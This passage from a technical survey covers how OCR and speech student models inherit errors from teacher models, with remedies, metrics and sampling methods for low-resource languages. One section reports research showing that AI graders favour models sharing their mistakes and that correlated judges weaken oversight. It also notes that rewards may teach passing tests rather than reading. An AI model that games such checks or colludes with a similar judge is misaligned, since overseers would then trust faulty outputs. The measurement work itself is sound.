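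The student then transcribed each image 28 times. Each attempt earned a reward based mainly on the share of tests it passed, and training made attempts that scored above the average for their image more likely. This stage used no teacher transcriptions as targets.

Taghadouini and colleagues adapted the method for LightOnOCR-2. They added penalties for repetitive text and for formulas that software cannot display, and rewarded the model for including page headers and footers, which olmOCR leaves out. The table gives scores on the olmOCR developers' benchmark before and after this training.

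| Model | Maths papers | Tables | Multi-column pages | Old scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR 2, trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 70.8 | 77.9 | 81.3 | 45.6 |
| The same, after rewards | 83.0 | 84.9 | 83.7 | 47.7 |
| LightOnOCR-2, trained on its teachers' labels | 84.9 | 86.7 | 84.6 | 47.0 |
| The same, after rewards | 89.6 | 89.0 | 84.8 | 42.2 |

Poznanski and colleagues report a rise of 6.4 points on multi-column pages since their previous release. Most of that gain was already present after the switch to GPT-4.1's labels, and the last 2.4 points came from the rewards and from averaging the weights of six training runs. Training on known page source had a larger effect on mathematics, raising that score by 12.2 points, more than the switch of labels had lowered it. The student was evidently capable of better mathematics than it had learned from its labels. But the rewards use the same kinds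 of test as the benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect practice at passing such tests.

In LightOnOCR-2, the share of outputs stuck in a loop fell from 1.14% to 0.50%. This is little evidence of where the loops came from, because a penalty can suppress an error regardless of its cause. Failures that no reward covered could also get worse. The score on old scans fell by 4.8 points, and on OmniDocBench the edit distance for English text rose from 0.059 to 0.082. Some of that rise may be due to formatting, which also affects edit distance. Taghadouini and colleagues also made a compromise version by adding only 40% of the change in weights to the earlier model, the same arithmetic as in Pseudo2Real. This version scored 45.4 on old scans and kept much of the improvement elsewhere.

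Neither team tested the rewards on a low-resource script, but the approach looks suitable for one, since the tests require only digital text and a font. The olmOCR benchmark includes a check for long repetitions and for characters from an unexpected language, which a team could adapt to penalize Latin letters on a Khmer page. However, the student learns nothing from a page if all 28 of its attempts fail every test, because they all receive the same reward.

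Rewards can reduce copied errors even when they are based on a teacher's faulty transcripts. Kumar and colleagues had their speech recogniser produce its own transcripts and rewarded it for coming close to the teacher's. In ordinary training with the same teacher and labels, the student had copied nearly all of the wrong words. With rewards, it copied 68% of the wrong words in transcripts with one error and 27% in transcripts with eleven or more. This is strong evidence that copying depends on how a student uses its labels as well as on what the labels contain.

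The student is rewarded for a wrong word only if it produces that word itself. If it has an independent 20% chance of making each of the teacher's errors, it will make three given errors together in fewer than 1% of its attempts. By the same logic, the method should do little against a mistake that the student was already inclined to make, such as reading ə as "e". When Kumar and colleagues first trained the student on the labels in the ordinary way and added the rewards afterwards, it did far worse than with rewards alone, because its attempts had become too similar to earn different rewards.

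### Small sets of human transcriptions

A more direct remedy is to transcribe some pages by hand. For *Comparative analysis of optical character recognition methods for Sámi texts*, Enstad, Trosterud and colleagues (2025) did this with pages in four Sámi languages from the collection of the National Library of Norway. North Sámi has more than 20,000 speakers, while South, Lule and Inari Sámi have fewer than 500 each. The library's existing OCR tended to replace Sámi letters with ones used in Norwegian. In a test of 848 lines, it read "ï" as "i" 137 times out of 160 and "á" as "å" 313 times out of 1,136. These errors are systematic, but the study gives no evidence that the old system learned them from a teacher.

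The researchers transcribed 58 pages by correcting drafts from a model that they retrained as they went. They fine-tuned three OCR systems on these pages and additional data. The character error rate fell from 3.38% to between 0.61% and 0.89%. A score for the Sámi letters, which combines missed and wrongly added letters on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 52.5 to between 94 and 97. Of the 137 cases where "ï" became "i", 24 remained with the new version of Tesseract, an open-source system, and 5 with Transkribus, a commercial one.

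This result came from the 58 pages together with 84,276 more lines transcribed by the best model at that point and 307,387 synthetic lines, which the researchers made by rendering existing Sámi text as images. For TrOCR, the third system, the character error rate on validation pages was 1.98% with the human transcriptions alone, 1.28% with the machine-transcribed lines added, 1.15% with the synthetic lines added instead, and 1.08% with both. Synthetic lines are correct by construction, but there were also more than three times as many of them as machine-transcribed lines, so the comparison does not show which kind of line is more useful.

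Pseudo-labels therefore helped here, where the teacher had already learned the Sámi letters from human transcriptions. However, when Enstad and colleagues added them to the human-transcribed pages for Transkribus, the character error rate rose from 1.28% to 1.48%, even though the word error rate fell from 4.34% to 4.02%. Letters that remained rare in the training data also stayed difficult. On a separate dictionary test, all three systems misread both occurrences of "ü", which appeared only five times in the human transcriptions.

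### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Needed in the low-resource language | Needed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo2Real | Recordings and a teacher's transcripts of them | Human transcripts of speech on which the teacher makes similar mistakes |
| Weighting the teacher (CHAD, EWAD+CPDP) | A human target for every training example | The teacher's probabilities |
| Iterative Calibration and Learning | Questions without answers | The teacher's probabilities and a way to check answers to similar questions |
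| Rewards from page source | Digital text and fonts | A student that sometimes succeeds |
| Teacher's transcripts as rewards | Recordings and a teacher's transcripts of them | A student that does not already share the teacher's mistakes |
| Human transcriptions | People who can read the language, and some pages | A model that reads a related script or language |

For a written language with a digital corpus but no transcribed pages, rendering text as images is probably the easiest first step. It gives correct targets for supervised training, and the same images can later supply rewards. A mostly spoken language has no such corpus, so Pseudo2Real or rewards from a teacher's transcripts may be the only options on this list until somebody transcribes speech.

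Even a small amount of transcription can be hard to arrange. Enstad and colleagues left out a fifth language, Skolt Sámi, because its spelling uses three apostrophe-like marks to show pronunciation, and transcribing them correctly takes some knowledge of the language. The four languages they covered use Latin letters, most of which the original models could already read. A script that a model has barely seen would need more than 58 pages. CHURRO's model, for example, still read Khmer handwriting poorly after training on human transcriptions.

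## Detecting and measuring inherited errors

To choose among these remedies, a team needs to know which of its student's errors came from the teacher. The procedure below uses a few hundred pages that were never used for training and that speakers of the language transcribed without seeing a model's draft. The team runs four models on these pages: the teacher, the student, a control student trained on human transcriptions, and the model that both students started from. Without a control student, the team can still find and sort the errors, but it will struggle to tell inherited errors from those that any model would make on a difficult page.

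### Scoring each language and script separately

Suppose 95% of the text in a test set is English, which a model reads with a character error rate of 1%, and the other 5% is Khmer, which it reads with an error rate of 60%. The pooled rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%

That pooled rate looks decent even though the model can't read Khmer. If a student halved the English rate to 0.5% and raised the Khmer rate to 70%, the pooled rate would be almost the same, at 3.98%.

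Real differences can be larger. *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) tested 16 systems on documents in 29 languages, mostly with ten pages for each language or collection. PeroOCR, a system built for historical documents, had an error rate of 6.1% on 19th-century German newspapers and 179.1% on Chinese handwriting. On the same Chinese pages, the error rate was 806% for LightOnOCR-2 and 8.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

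Even within one language, a few outputs with very high error rates can distort the average. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested LightOnOCR on 3,197 lines from printed Arabic books. The model got stuck repeating itself on 49 lines, which had an average error rate of 6,894%. Its mean error rate was 234% without those lines and 335% with them, while its median was 15.4%. A team should therefore report both the median and the mean, along with the share of lines that went badly wrong.

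The scoring also has to preserve the details that matter in the language. A score that ignores combining marks, as the one used by Kargaran and colleagues can, would not penalise a student that had learned to drop every tone mark.

### Separating the kinds of error

Text in the wrong script is the easiest error to count. Unicode records which script each letter belongs to, so a program can find Latin letters in a transcription of a Russian page even where they look identical to Cyrillic ones. Karamolegkou and colleagues found runs of Latin letters in 0.1% to 2.7% of Arabic lines transcribed by five vision-language models, depending on the model. Two traditional OCR systems, Tesseract and Kraken, produced none.

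Counting letters from outside the expected script is safer than forbidding them. Restricting five models to Greek script, punctuation and spaces on Ancient Greek pages raised their median error rates by 12 to 75 percentage points and left one model with only 769 usable tokens.

To find wrong characters, a program aligns the output with the human transcription and counts how often the model wrote one letter in place of another. A systematic error appears as one large count, such as 600 cases of ə read as "e", while random errors are spread over many small counts. It also helps to record whether the resulting word exists. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) did this for 18th-century English. Of its two fine-tuned models, the vision-language model Qwen had the lower character error rate, 0.60% against 1.05% for TrOCR, but it sometimes modernised old spellings,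 which a reader would have trouble noticing without the page image.

Invented text appears as output words that match nothing in the human transcription. Someone has to check the image before counting these words as invented, because transcribers often leave out page numbers, running heads and footnotes. Unmatched text made up 31.7% of the apparent errors that Karamolegkou and colleagues counted for Kraken on the Greek pages, and most of it was on the page.

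Comparing the number of times each character occurs with the sequence of characters exposes reading-order errors. Let *missing* be how many characters the output lacks, counting each letter's occurrences regardless of position, and *extra* how many it has too many of. Then

order-free error rate = max(missing, extra) / characters in the correct text

The sign from the introduction has "the well" on one line and "is dry" on the next. If the model reads "well" as "wall", one "e" is missing and there is one extra "a", so the order-free rate is 1/15, the same as the ordinary character error rate. If it swaps the two lines, no characters are missing or extra, so the order-free rate is zero. The ordinary rate is 14/15, and the difference between the two rates is due entirely to order.

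On a long page, letter counts can match by accident, because an "e" misread as "a" in one place cancels an "a" misread as "e" in another. Counting whole words makes this less likely. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025) reports such a "bag of words" word error rate alongside the ordinary rates.

### Counting the errors that student and teacher share

Once the program has matched misplaced blocks to their correct positions, the team can compare the models character by character. In an invented test of 1,000 characters, the teacher misreads 100 and the student 120. If their errors were independent, the expected number of characters that both misread would be

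1,000 × 0.10 × 0.12 = 12

The actual number is 70. Most of the excess could still come from characters that are hard for any model to read, such as faint ones. The control student gives an estimate of how many do. It also misreads 120 characters, including 30 that the teacher misread.

| Errors | Student | Control student |
|---|---|---|
| Where the teacher was also wrong | 70 | 30 |
| Where the teacher was right | 50 | 90 |
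| Total | 120 | 120 |

Difficulty and chance together account for about 30 of the student's 70 shared errors, so about 40 are attributable to the teacher's outputs. Those outputs also removed about 40 other errors. The two students therefore have the same error rate, and comparing their scores would not reveal the teacher's effect.

Even if the student and the control have different totals, the first row is still informative, because both numbers are out of the same 100 characters. But errors cluster, so one badly scanned page could produce a large difference. To see how much the result varies, the team should recalculate the difference many times on random selections of whole pages, and train more than one student and control.

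Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe an existing measure called error consistency, which puts such comparisons on a common scale:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree here if both are right or both are wrong. In the example, the teacher and student are both right on 850 characters and both wrong on 70, so their observed agreement is 0.92. Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.804, which gives k = 0.59. For the teacher and the control, k is 0.18.

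### Identical wrong answers

Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when both misread a letter, even if one reads ə as "e" and the other reads it as "o". Identical wrong answers are much stronger evidence of copying, because a smudge can make two models fail on the same letter but is less likely to make them write the same wrong one. In the example, chance would produce 12 shared errors, but only 12/49, or about 0.24, identical ones if the alphabet has 50 characters and every wrong letter is equally likely.

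Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It can also use the probabilities that each model gives to its answers, but it works without them. For questions with *m* options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, chance agreement becomes

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

For the teacher and student in the example, the score is 0.61 if all 70 shared errors are identical and 0.28 if none are. The formula assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, but ə looks far more like "e" than like "k", so two unrelated models may well confuse the same pair. The control student is still needed to measure how often that happens.

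The most convincing evidence of inheritance is an error that a student would not make by chance. *ErrOPD* (2026) trained a teacher on lists of item codes in which the seventh code was sometimes B0ZQXJ7V4K, a string that appeared in none of the inputs. The teacher wrote the string in 148 of 800 test outputs and a student without that training never did, so a later student that wrote it would almost certainly have got it from the teacher. However, a student trained on its own outputs, with the teacher supplying the target probabilities, stopped writing a real code in seventh place but did not learn the teacher's string. A student can therefore inherit a failure without copying the wrong answer, so the absence of identical errors does not rule out inheritance.

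Shared wrong answers may also reveal a connection between real models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

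A stronger test is to train two students on labels from different teachers, using the same starting weights and the same pages. The team looks at characters that both teachers misread in different ways, for example where teacher A writes "e" for ə and teacher B writes "a". If student A mostly writes "e" there and student B mostly writes "a", neither the difficulty of the image nor the starting weights can explain the pattern. Poznanski and colleagues have trained such a pair for olmOCR, one student on GPT-4o's labels and one on GPT-4.1's, but the published comparison is of benchmark scores.

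Testing the student model before it trains on the teacher's labels helps show whether those labels introduced an error. If the model already read ə as "e", the labels may have preserved the error but did not introduce it. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) similarly uses the student before distillation as a reference to detect whether one language model learned from another. Its controlled tests mostly pair teachers and students from different US companies, because many current models may already have learned from each other's outputs. A team testing for inherited errors has the same problem if its starting model and its teacher were both derived from the same earlier model.

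### Why a related checker misses mistakes

Many teams prefer to check the student's output with another model instead of paying people to do it. A checker related to the teacher may accept the errors that the student inherited, which is also a risk with dots.ocr's checker.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers to questions with known answers, without seeing the correct ones. The graders gave higher grades to models whose mistakes were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84, and a weaker link remained after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

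A checker from another company can still make many of the same errors. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Identical errors were more common between models that shared a company or a basic design. They were also more common between more accurate models, even those with nothing obvious in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

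Adding more checkers has limited value for the same reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would be equally informative gives

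10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

These studies cover exam questions, forecasts and judgements, where every model can give the same plausible wrong answer. Misread letters may be less correlated, but they are not independent either. In the Arabic test by Karamolegkou and colleagues, all seven systems misread the same 946 words out of 32,892, including Kraken and Tesseract, which work quite differently from vision-language models. In Greek there were only 13 such words out of 17,232.

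A team can measure how many of the teacher's known errors its own checker accepts. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. For transcription, the trusted set could be the human-transcribed pages.

### Blank pages and altered text

A correct transcription of an ordinary page doesn't show whether the model read a word or guessed it. On a blank page, any text the model outputs is invented, as it was when Zolkepli tested Whisper on recordings without speech. The test set should include blank pages with stains or faint print showing through from the other side, which are more likely to trigger invented text than a clean white image. If the student and teacher invent the same sentence and the control does not, the teacher's labels are the likely source.

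A related probe removes the image altogether. For each token that a model wrote, Karamolegkou and colleagues calculated

image gain = log p(token | image, prompt) − log p(token | prompt)

A gain near zero means the model would have found the token about as likely without seeing the page. When olmOCR-2 replaced a Greek word with a different one, the median gain was 0.17, so the image made the wrong token only about 1.2 times as probable. When it got just an accent or similar detail wrong, the image made the token about four times as probable. Its wrong words therefore depended heavily on its language prior. Qwen3-VL-8B had the opposite pattern, with a gain of 1.97 for wrong words and 1.30 for wrong details. olmOCR-2 learned from GPT-4.1's transcriptions, but the study did not test its base model, so its reliance on the prior may predate that training.

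The same study also tested models on text that no language prior would predict. The researchers took Ancient Greek and Arabic prose, shuffled either the words in a sentence or the letters within words, and rendered the result as page images. Models were scored against the altered text, so restoring the original counted as an error. The table shows the rise in median character error rate, in percentage points, from the original text to the most heavily altered version.

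| System | Greek, words shuffled | Arabic, words shuffled | Greek, letters shuffled | Arabic, letters shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Tesseract | 0.0 | −0.4 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| LightOnOCR | 0.2 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 0.2 | 1.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |
| olmOCR-2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.4 | 1.2 | 16.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 42.5 | 26.2 |

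Shuffling words made little difference, but shuffling letters hurt every vision-language model more than either traditional system, in both languages. This may be because the models are biased toward familiar words, but they might also be worse at reading unfamiliar letter sequences. In Arabic, moving a letter can also change its shape, but this did not consistently explain the losses.

In the Amazon study *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues checked what the models wrote instead. They altered some of the longer words in 1,706 English documents in three ways. "Standard" became "stsnbard" with similar-looking letters, "sdanartd" with the inner letters scrambled, or "xkpmewqi" with random letters. They told the models not to add any text that was not in the document. The table gives results for the 891 scientific papers in the set. The first column shows how far a word-accuracy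 score out of 100 dropped when the altered words had similar-looking letters. The other columns show the percentage of altered words the model failed to copy for which it wrote the original word.

| Model | Drop in score | Similar letters | Scrambled letters | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 14.2 | 64.4 | 54.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 12.4 | 80.2 | 69.0 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 8.5 | 37.9 | 44.9 | 0.1 |
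| MinerU2.5 | 7.6 | 49.6 | 18.4 | 0.1 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 2.9 | 62.8 | 33.1 | 0.4 |
| GLM-OCR | 1.6 | 66.3 | 25.0 | 0.4 |
| Tesseract | 0.2 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Tesseract's 14.7% is a rough estimate of how often an ordinary misreading happens to undo a swap of similar letters. The other models restored the original far more often, so they evidently used their knowledge of English. With random letters, they had nothing left to recognise and almost never produced the original. The larger Qwen model copied more of the altered text correctly than the smaller one, but when it failed, it was more likely to write a real word. A stronger teacher may therefore make fewer errors of this kind, but those it makes may be harder to spot.

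Neither study tests inheritance, but a team could test it by running its four models on altered pages in its own language. If the student restores more words than the control, the team can attribute the difference to the teacher's outputs. Irawan and colleagues ran a small version of this test with 50 non-words.

Altered text can also help locate the cause of an error. Suppose an Azerbaijani student model transcribes *gəl* as *gel*. The team can test it on printed made-up words that contain ə. If the model transcribes ə correctly there, it can recognize the letter, and a prior for Turkish is causing the error in the real word. If it writes "e" in the made-up words too, it has probably not learned to tell the letters apart.

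### Checking text that has no correct version

Most pages that a team wants to transcribe have no human transcription, so the methods above don't apply to them directly. The easiest substitute is a word list. *Evaluation of HTR models without Ground Truth Material* (2022) uses the share of output words that occur in a reference collection of the same language, and a similar share for sequences of two to seven characters. In *Common Corpus* (2025), Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues describe two detectors they used on scanned books and newspapers. OCRoscope looks for seven-character sequences that a language-identification program doesn't recognise, and covers at least 80 languages. It is fast but less accurate on documents with few errors. The other detector, a language model with 400 million parameters trained to label OCR errors, is more accurate but slower.

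All of these methods detect text that doesn't resemble the language, so they work best on the garbled output of older OCR systems. Vision-language models more often replace one real word with another. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that when the five models misread an Arabic word, the output was another real word 44.5% of the time, compared with 21.9% for Kraken. A word list would therefore miss nearly half of the five models' errors. In a low-resource language, a short word list will also flag many correct words. A list built from the teacher's transcriptions may contain the teacher's misspellings too.

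Comparing the output with another model's, as some of the filters do, can catch fluent errors. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of detector on 1,000 pages that people had sorted into four quality bands. Measuring agreement with one other model identified the bands with F1 scores of 48 to 51 out of 100, where F1 combines the share of a band's pages that the method finds with the share of its choices that are right. Asking the same model to grade the transcription scored 36 to 40. The agreement method still put many pages in the wrong band. It may do worse on other scripts, and test sets such as *OCR-Quality* (2025), which has 1,000 human-scored pages, consist mainly of Chinese and English.

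If two models disagree on 6% of characters, at least one of them is wrong on each of those, so their error rates must add up to at least 6%. Their agreement on the rest sets no upper limit, because both can make the same error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) derives a minimum for the shared error of several models without using correct answers, but also shows that shared errors that are consistent with each other produce no contradiction to detect.

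Some languages have no second OCR system to compare against. Kashmiri has about 6.8 million speakers in India, but according to *From Zero to OCR* (2026), none of six widely used OCR engines supports it. Several support Urdu or Persian, which use related scripts. But a model trained on Urdu is biased toward Urdu words, so two such models could agree on the same wrong spelling.

### What a low average error can hide

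People who know the language remain the most reliable check, and a study of a Uruguayan archive shows what they should look for. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño et al., 2026) tested 17 systems on 175 page images from microfilms made mostly during the 1973–1985 dictatorship. Historians and human rights investigators use these records to identify victims. The best model, Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode, had a median character error rate of 1.72%, but its mean was 11.17% because it failed badly on some pages.

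The more worrying errors hardly affected either figure. Models substituted wrong names of people and countries, usually where the print was legible, and added people to lists of names. On a page of 2,000 characters, replacing one six-letter surname with another raises the character error rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. One model, Surya, tended to read unclear Spanish words as English ones, which suggests a bias toward English. Spanish is a well-resourced language, and such substitutions could well be more common in a language that the model handles less well.

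Most of the vision-language models tested wrote plausible words where part of a page was completely unreadable, despite an instruction to mark illegible text. Different models invented different words, so comparing their outputs would have revealed the errors. But a student and its teacher might invent the same words, in which case comparing their outputs would miss the error. Gardella and colleagues suggest marking names, dates and other key facts in test documents and scoring them separately.

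### Sampling by speakers

A team with no correct transcriptions can draw lines at random from the student's output and have speakers compare each with its image. If they find no fault in 300 lines, the true share of faulty lines is probably below about 1%. The reasoning is that if a share *p* of all lines were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If *p* is 1%, the chance of finding no inventions in 300 lines is about 5%. When none of *n* lines is faulty, the upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so ruling out inventions in more than one line per thousand takes about 3,000 faultless lines. One faulty line among 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The lines should come from many pages, since 300 lines from one clean book are weak evidence about the rest of the collection.

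The rule works only if readers notice every error, which is unlikely when the wrong text is fluent. The team can add lines with known errors, such as exchanged names and swapped letters, without telling the readers, and count how many of those errors they catch. Alternatively, a speaker can transcribe the lines without seeing the output, which is slower but doesn't depend on readers noticing errors.

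Rare letters need their own test sample. If a letter occurs in one line out of 200, there is a 22% chance that 300 random lines won't include it. If the student always misreads the letter, searching its output won't find those lines either. Speakers then have to pick the test lines from the page images, for instance from the part of a printed dictionary where the words begin with that letter.
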